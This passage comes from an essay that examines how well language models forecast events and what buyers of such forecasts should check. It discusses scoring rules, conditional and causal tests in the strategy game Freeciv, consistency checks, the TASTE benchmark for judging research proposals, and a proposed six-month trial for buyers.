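| 10% | Yes | 1 | 0.0064 |

This client would lose money by choosing the adviser with the better expected score. The 0.5% forecast costs the client 1 unit on average but worsens the adviser's expected score by only 0.000225, about a seventy-fifth of the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench. The 10% forecast costs the client nothing but worsens the score 28 times as much. Under the log score, its penalty is still four times as large.

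If a different precaution cost 5 units, the 10% forecast would be the harmful one. The precaution would be worth buying only if the probability were above 5%, and the client who believed 10% would spend 5 units to avoid an expected loss of 2. An average score can't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on the client's decision.

A client should also allow for the adviser being wrong. Suppose the adviser says 0.5%, but the client thinks the right figure might be 4%. If the client thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that 4% is right, the weighted average is above 1% and the precaution is worth buying. To reject 4% at the usual 5% significance level, the client would need about 75 independent forecasts of similar events, none of which happened. Few advisers have such a record for the kind of disaster the client fears.

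Low forecasts can also mislead people who are trying to make something happen. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch gave it 1% and Preseen 2.2%. The essay's author, whose movement has put a lot of money and energy into such a treaty, did not give up on it because the author thought the question was unlike those the systems had forecast well.

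A stronger reason not to give up is that neither forecast shows how much the campaign affects the chance of a treaty. If $10 million of campaigning would raise the chance from 1% to 1.2%, and a treaty would be worth $10 billion, the expected benefit would be $20 million. But a 50% forecast would be no reason to donate if the treaty were just as likely without the money.

### Can language models forecast the effect of a decision?

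About a year ago, FRI tested language models on conditional forecasts, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. According to Alexander, the models didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. In November 2026, the researchers he spoke to thought language models were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the models compared with an average smart person.

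Causal forecasts are harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the option not taken. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes how FRI gets around this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations compete over hundreds of turns. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give each model a report on the state of every civilization. They copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the software play on. They can then score forecasts about both the original game and the changed one.

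In pilot tests, the researchers either switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the changed game better, on average, when told about the change, so their forecasts captured some of its effects. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.360 when told about the new government, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%. It scored 0.169 on its ordinary forecasts and 0.165 when given a condition that changed nothing. These results are compatible if the new government made the game much harder to predict, and being told about it only partly made up for that.

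The models also underestimated how badly things could go. For each civilization's treasury, they estimated a level that it had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the longest-range forecasts, about half of the treasuries ended up below that level. A finance ministry that relied on forecasts like these would hold far too little in reserve.

Strategy also involves judging whether an early advantage will last. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) tested six language models on pairs of Freeciv positions. They picked the more promising position 77% to 82% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 26% to 34% of the time when the position with the higher current score had the worse future. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the score is usually a helpful clue and the researchers chose those pairs because it was misleading. But in the first tenth of the game the score was misleading 55%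 of the time, so a good judge would have ignored it.

It is unclear how much of this applies outside the game. Lee and colleagues describe their causal tests as demonstrations and note that the computer opponents follow fixed rules, unlike human adversaries. Language models' rankings in the game correlated only moderately (0.43) with their rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which introduces another benchmark based on Freeciv, warns that good performance on it doesn't validate policy recommendations for human societies. Alexander is more hopeful and thinks that although the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting could be similar in both.

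### Checks that don't need an outcome

A client can test some forecasts before the outcomes are known, because related probabilities must be consistent. If an adviser gives a bill a 40% chance of passing, and a factory a 50% chance of closing if the bill passes, the chance that both happen must be 20%. If the adviser says 30%, at least one of the three probabilities is wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules of this kind. Forecasters that broke the rule for conditional probabilities more badly also had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Other rules were less useful for predicting accuracy. On the news questions, forecasters whose probabilities for an event and its opposite were further from adding up to 100% had slightly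 better scores.

The language models in that study are now old. Forecasts from the reasoning model o1-mini seriously broke the conditional rule on 41% of the platform questions and 66% of the news questions. A serious break is about as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that newer models are inconsistent too. They asked 15 models about stock returns and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against each model's answers. In one set of answers, a small fall had a 40% chance, a small rise 38%, and one or the other 82%, although the first two add up to 78%. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount bet for GPT-OSS-120B and 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

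The forecasts became more inconsistent when the questions linked two companies or several days, and more so when the researchers added the company's name and a news headline. Irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold. A government's questions about a trade dispute would involve many linked events and pages of background, so a language model's forecasts about the dispute may be less consistent than the same model's answers to simple questions.

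A forecaster can pass these checks without being accurate. Somebody who answers 50% to everything passes several of them, and so does somebody who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted its own forecasts to remove inconsistencies, and it became more consistent on the rules it was adjusted for but not reliably more accurate. A client can therefore reject an adviser because of a bad result, but a good result is only weak evidence of accuracy, especially if the adviser knew which checks to expect.

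### Choosing questions and judging proposals

Clients often don't know which events to watch. McCaslin and colleagues rated the questions from FRI's conditional trees project by asking eight skilled forecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimated probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A question rated highly if it had a good chance of changing that estimate by a large amount.

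The project's questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths and a weak response to them. The popular questions included a famous bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test. But only eight forecasters took part, and the questions don't start to resolve until 2030, so nobody knows whether the forecasters will change their minds as much as they predicted. The method also took a lot of labor, some of which the researchers suggest language models could do. That would be a good use for the models even if their own forecasts were mediocre.

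Investigating a question can change a client's estimate a lot without helping the client make a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 units, so it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 1%. If the client's estimate is 5% and an investigation would move it to either 2% or 8%, the investigation is worth nothing because the client will buy the precaution regardless. If the estimate is instead 0.8%, and an investigation has a one-in-five chance of raising it to 3.2% and will otherwise lower it to 0.2%, the client would buy only if the estimate rose. The investigation would reduce the expected cost from 0.8 to 0.36 units, so it is worth up to 0.44 units, even though it moves the estimate by fewer percentage points.

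Funders and laboratories also need someone to judge proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had language models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five.

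Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's result could be luck. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

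TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. But because the results are this close to guessing, a laboratory should for now let people decide which studies to fund.

### Why use them anyway?

The strongest argument for using language-model forecasts is that most clients would otherwise have no careful forecast. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a team of human superforecasters would need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars to answer a question that FutureSearch answered in five minutes for $8. Few organizations would pay that much except for their most important decisions. Prediction markets are cheap to consult, but they cover only questions that interest traders, and traders may exploit differences between a question's wording and its intended meaning.

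The alternative to a language model's forecast is often the opinion of a colleague or consultant who has never tracked the accuracy of their predictions. The average expert in Tetlock's early research barely beat chance, so a model somewhat worse than a superforecaster could still be an improvement. A model can also forecast far more questions. For $4,000 a month, a ministry could get forecasts on 500 questions and have its staff investigate the dozen that surprised them most. A mistaken forecast would then waste some staff time but would not determine any decision.

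The research behind a forecast may be more useful than the probability. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun et al., 2026) tested language-model agents on 345 resolved questions, giving them only evidence from before each forecast date. Access to this evidence improved accuracy more than any other factor it varied, but the agents still struggled to turn good evidence into calibrated probabilities. A client who reads the sources may notice something important even if the agent's probability is poor.

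### Reasons for caution

Asking several language models is less of a safeguard than it seems. If five forecasts are each typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 9.2 points. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and use the same news, so their errors could well be this correlated.

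The study of extreme forecasts by Merrill and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that models share errors. It gave models from several companies US house prices up to December 2005, without saying what the numbers were. When forecasting three years ahead, through the crash, the more capable models did worse (a rank correlation of −0.67). Telling the models that the numbers were house prices largely removed this pattern. The same kind of hint didn't help with hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. The study compared models' accuracy and didn't directly measure whether they made the same errors, but its results suggest that a client shouldn't be reassured when the best models all forecast that a boom will continue. If many banks or ministries bought the same forecasts, they could all make the same mistake at once.

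Advice can also change the outcome. Suppose an adviser correctly gives a bank a 40% chance of failing, and the regulator responds with a rescue that cuts the chance to 5%. The adviser's expected Brier score is 0.17, worse than the 0.0475 of someone who said 5% all along, even though the warning was valuable. Giving separate forecasts with and without a rescue would solve the scoring problem, but publishing a 40% forecast might still frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and cause the failure.

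Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, also worries about deliberate influence. He quotes Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction and power, as saying that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that would make the forecasts. A government that asks an AI company's model how a new AI law would turn out should at least get a second opinion from people with no stake in the answer.

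Clients may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. They will have spent the money before they can check a forecast about 2040, and language models can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Harford points out that people who buy a forecast miss the thinking that goes into making one, much like students who have a model write their essays. Planning exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to work through a problem. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarization. Clients can keep some of these benefits by having their staff write down their own forecasts before they see the system's.

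### A test for buyers

A buyer could learn a lot about a system from a six-month private test. The buyer writes 300 questions, the staff record their forecasts, and then the system records its own, all before anyone knows the outcomes. At $8 each, the system's forecasts would cost $2,400. The test should have five parts, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Part of the test | What it can reveal | Evidence that it matters |
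|---|---|---|
| Separate scores by difficulty | Whether the system is good at uncertain questions | Strong: half of the forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions were on near-certain ones |
| A stated baseline | Whether the system improves on a simple rule, a market price or the staff | Strong: three quarters of ForecastBench's public entries did no better than copying a price |
| Questions from the client's own field | Whether general skill carries over | Good for AI progress, which skilled forecasters have repeatedly underestimated; weaker for other fields |
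| Conditional questions | Whether the system can forecast under each option | Moderate: language models did worse on them in FRI's test, but those models are out of date |
| A log of confident misses | Whether the system dismisses things that happen | Mostly arithmetic: one costly miss hardly affects an average score |

Nobody appears to have tested whether buyers who do all this end up with better advice.

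The buyer should sort questions by difficulty using a market price or the staff's forecasts, not the system's own forecasts. At least 100 of the questions should be uncertain. With fewer, luck could easily explain a difference of 0.02 between the system and the baseline. The questions should also resemble the decisions the buyer faces, including the new and poorly documented situations that Good Judgment finds missing from benchmarks.

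A buyer can test conditional forecasts by asking what will happen if a bill passes and what will happen if it fails, then scoring whichever forecast applies. This doesn't test causal forecasts, but some buyers can test those with a lottery. For example, a funder with 200 equally good applicants and money for 100 could choose the recipients at random. The system would forecast how many applicants will succeed in each group, and the funder could compare the predicted difference with the actual one.

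The log of confident misses should include every forecast below 5% or above 95%, even the correct ones, because the number of misses means little without the total. If 200 calibrated forecasts average 2%, about four of the events should happen, and if the events are independent, the chance of ten or more is below 1%. For each miss, the buyer should also record the loss that acting on the forecast would have caused. A system may still be a useful adviser after wrongly dismissing four minor strikes, but the loss from a single wrongly dismissed bank failure may exceed everything its good forecasts saved.
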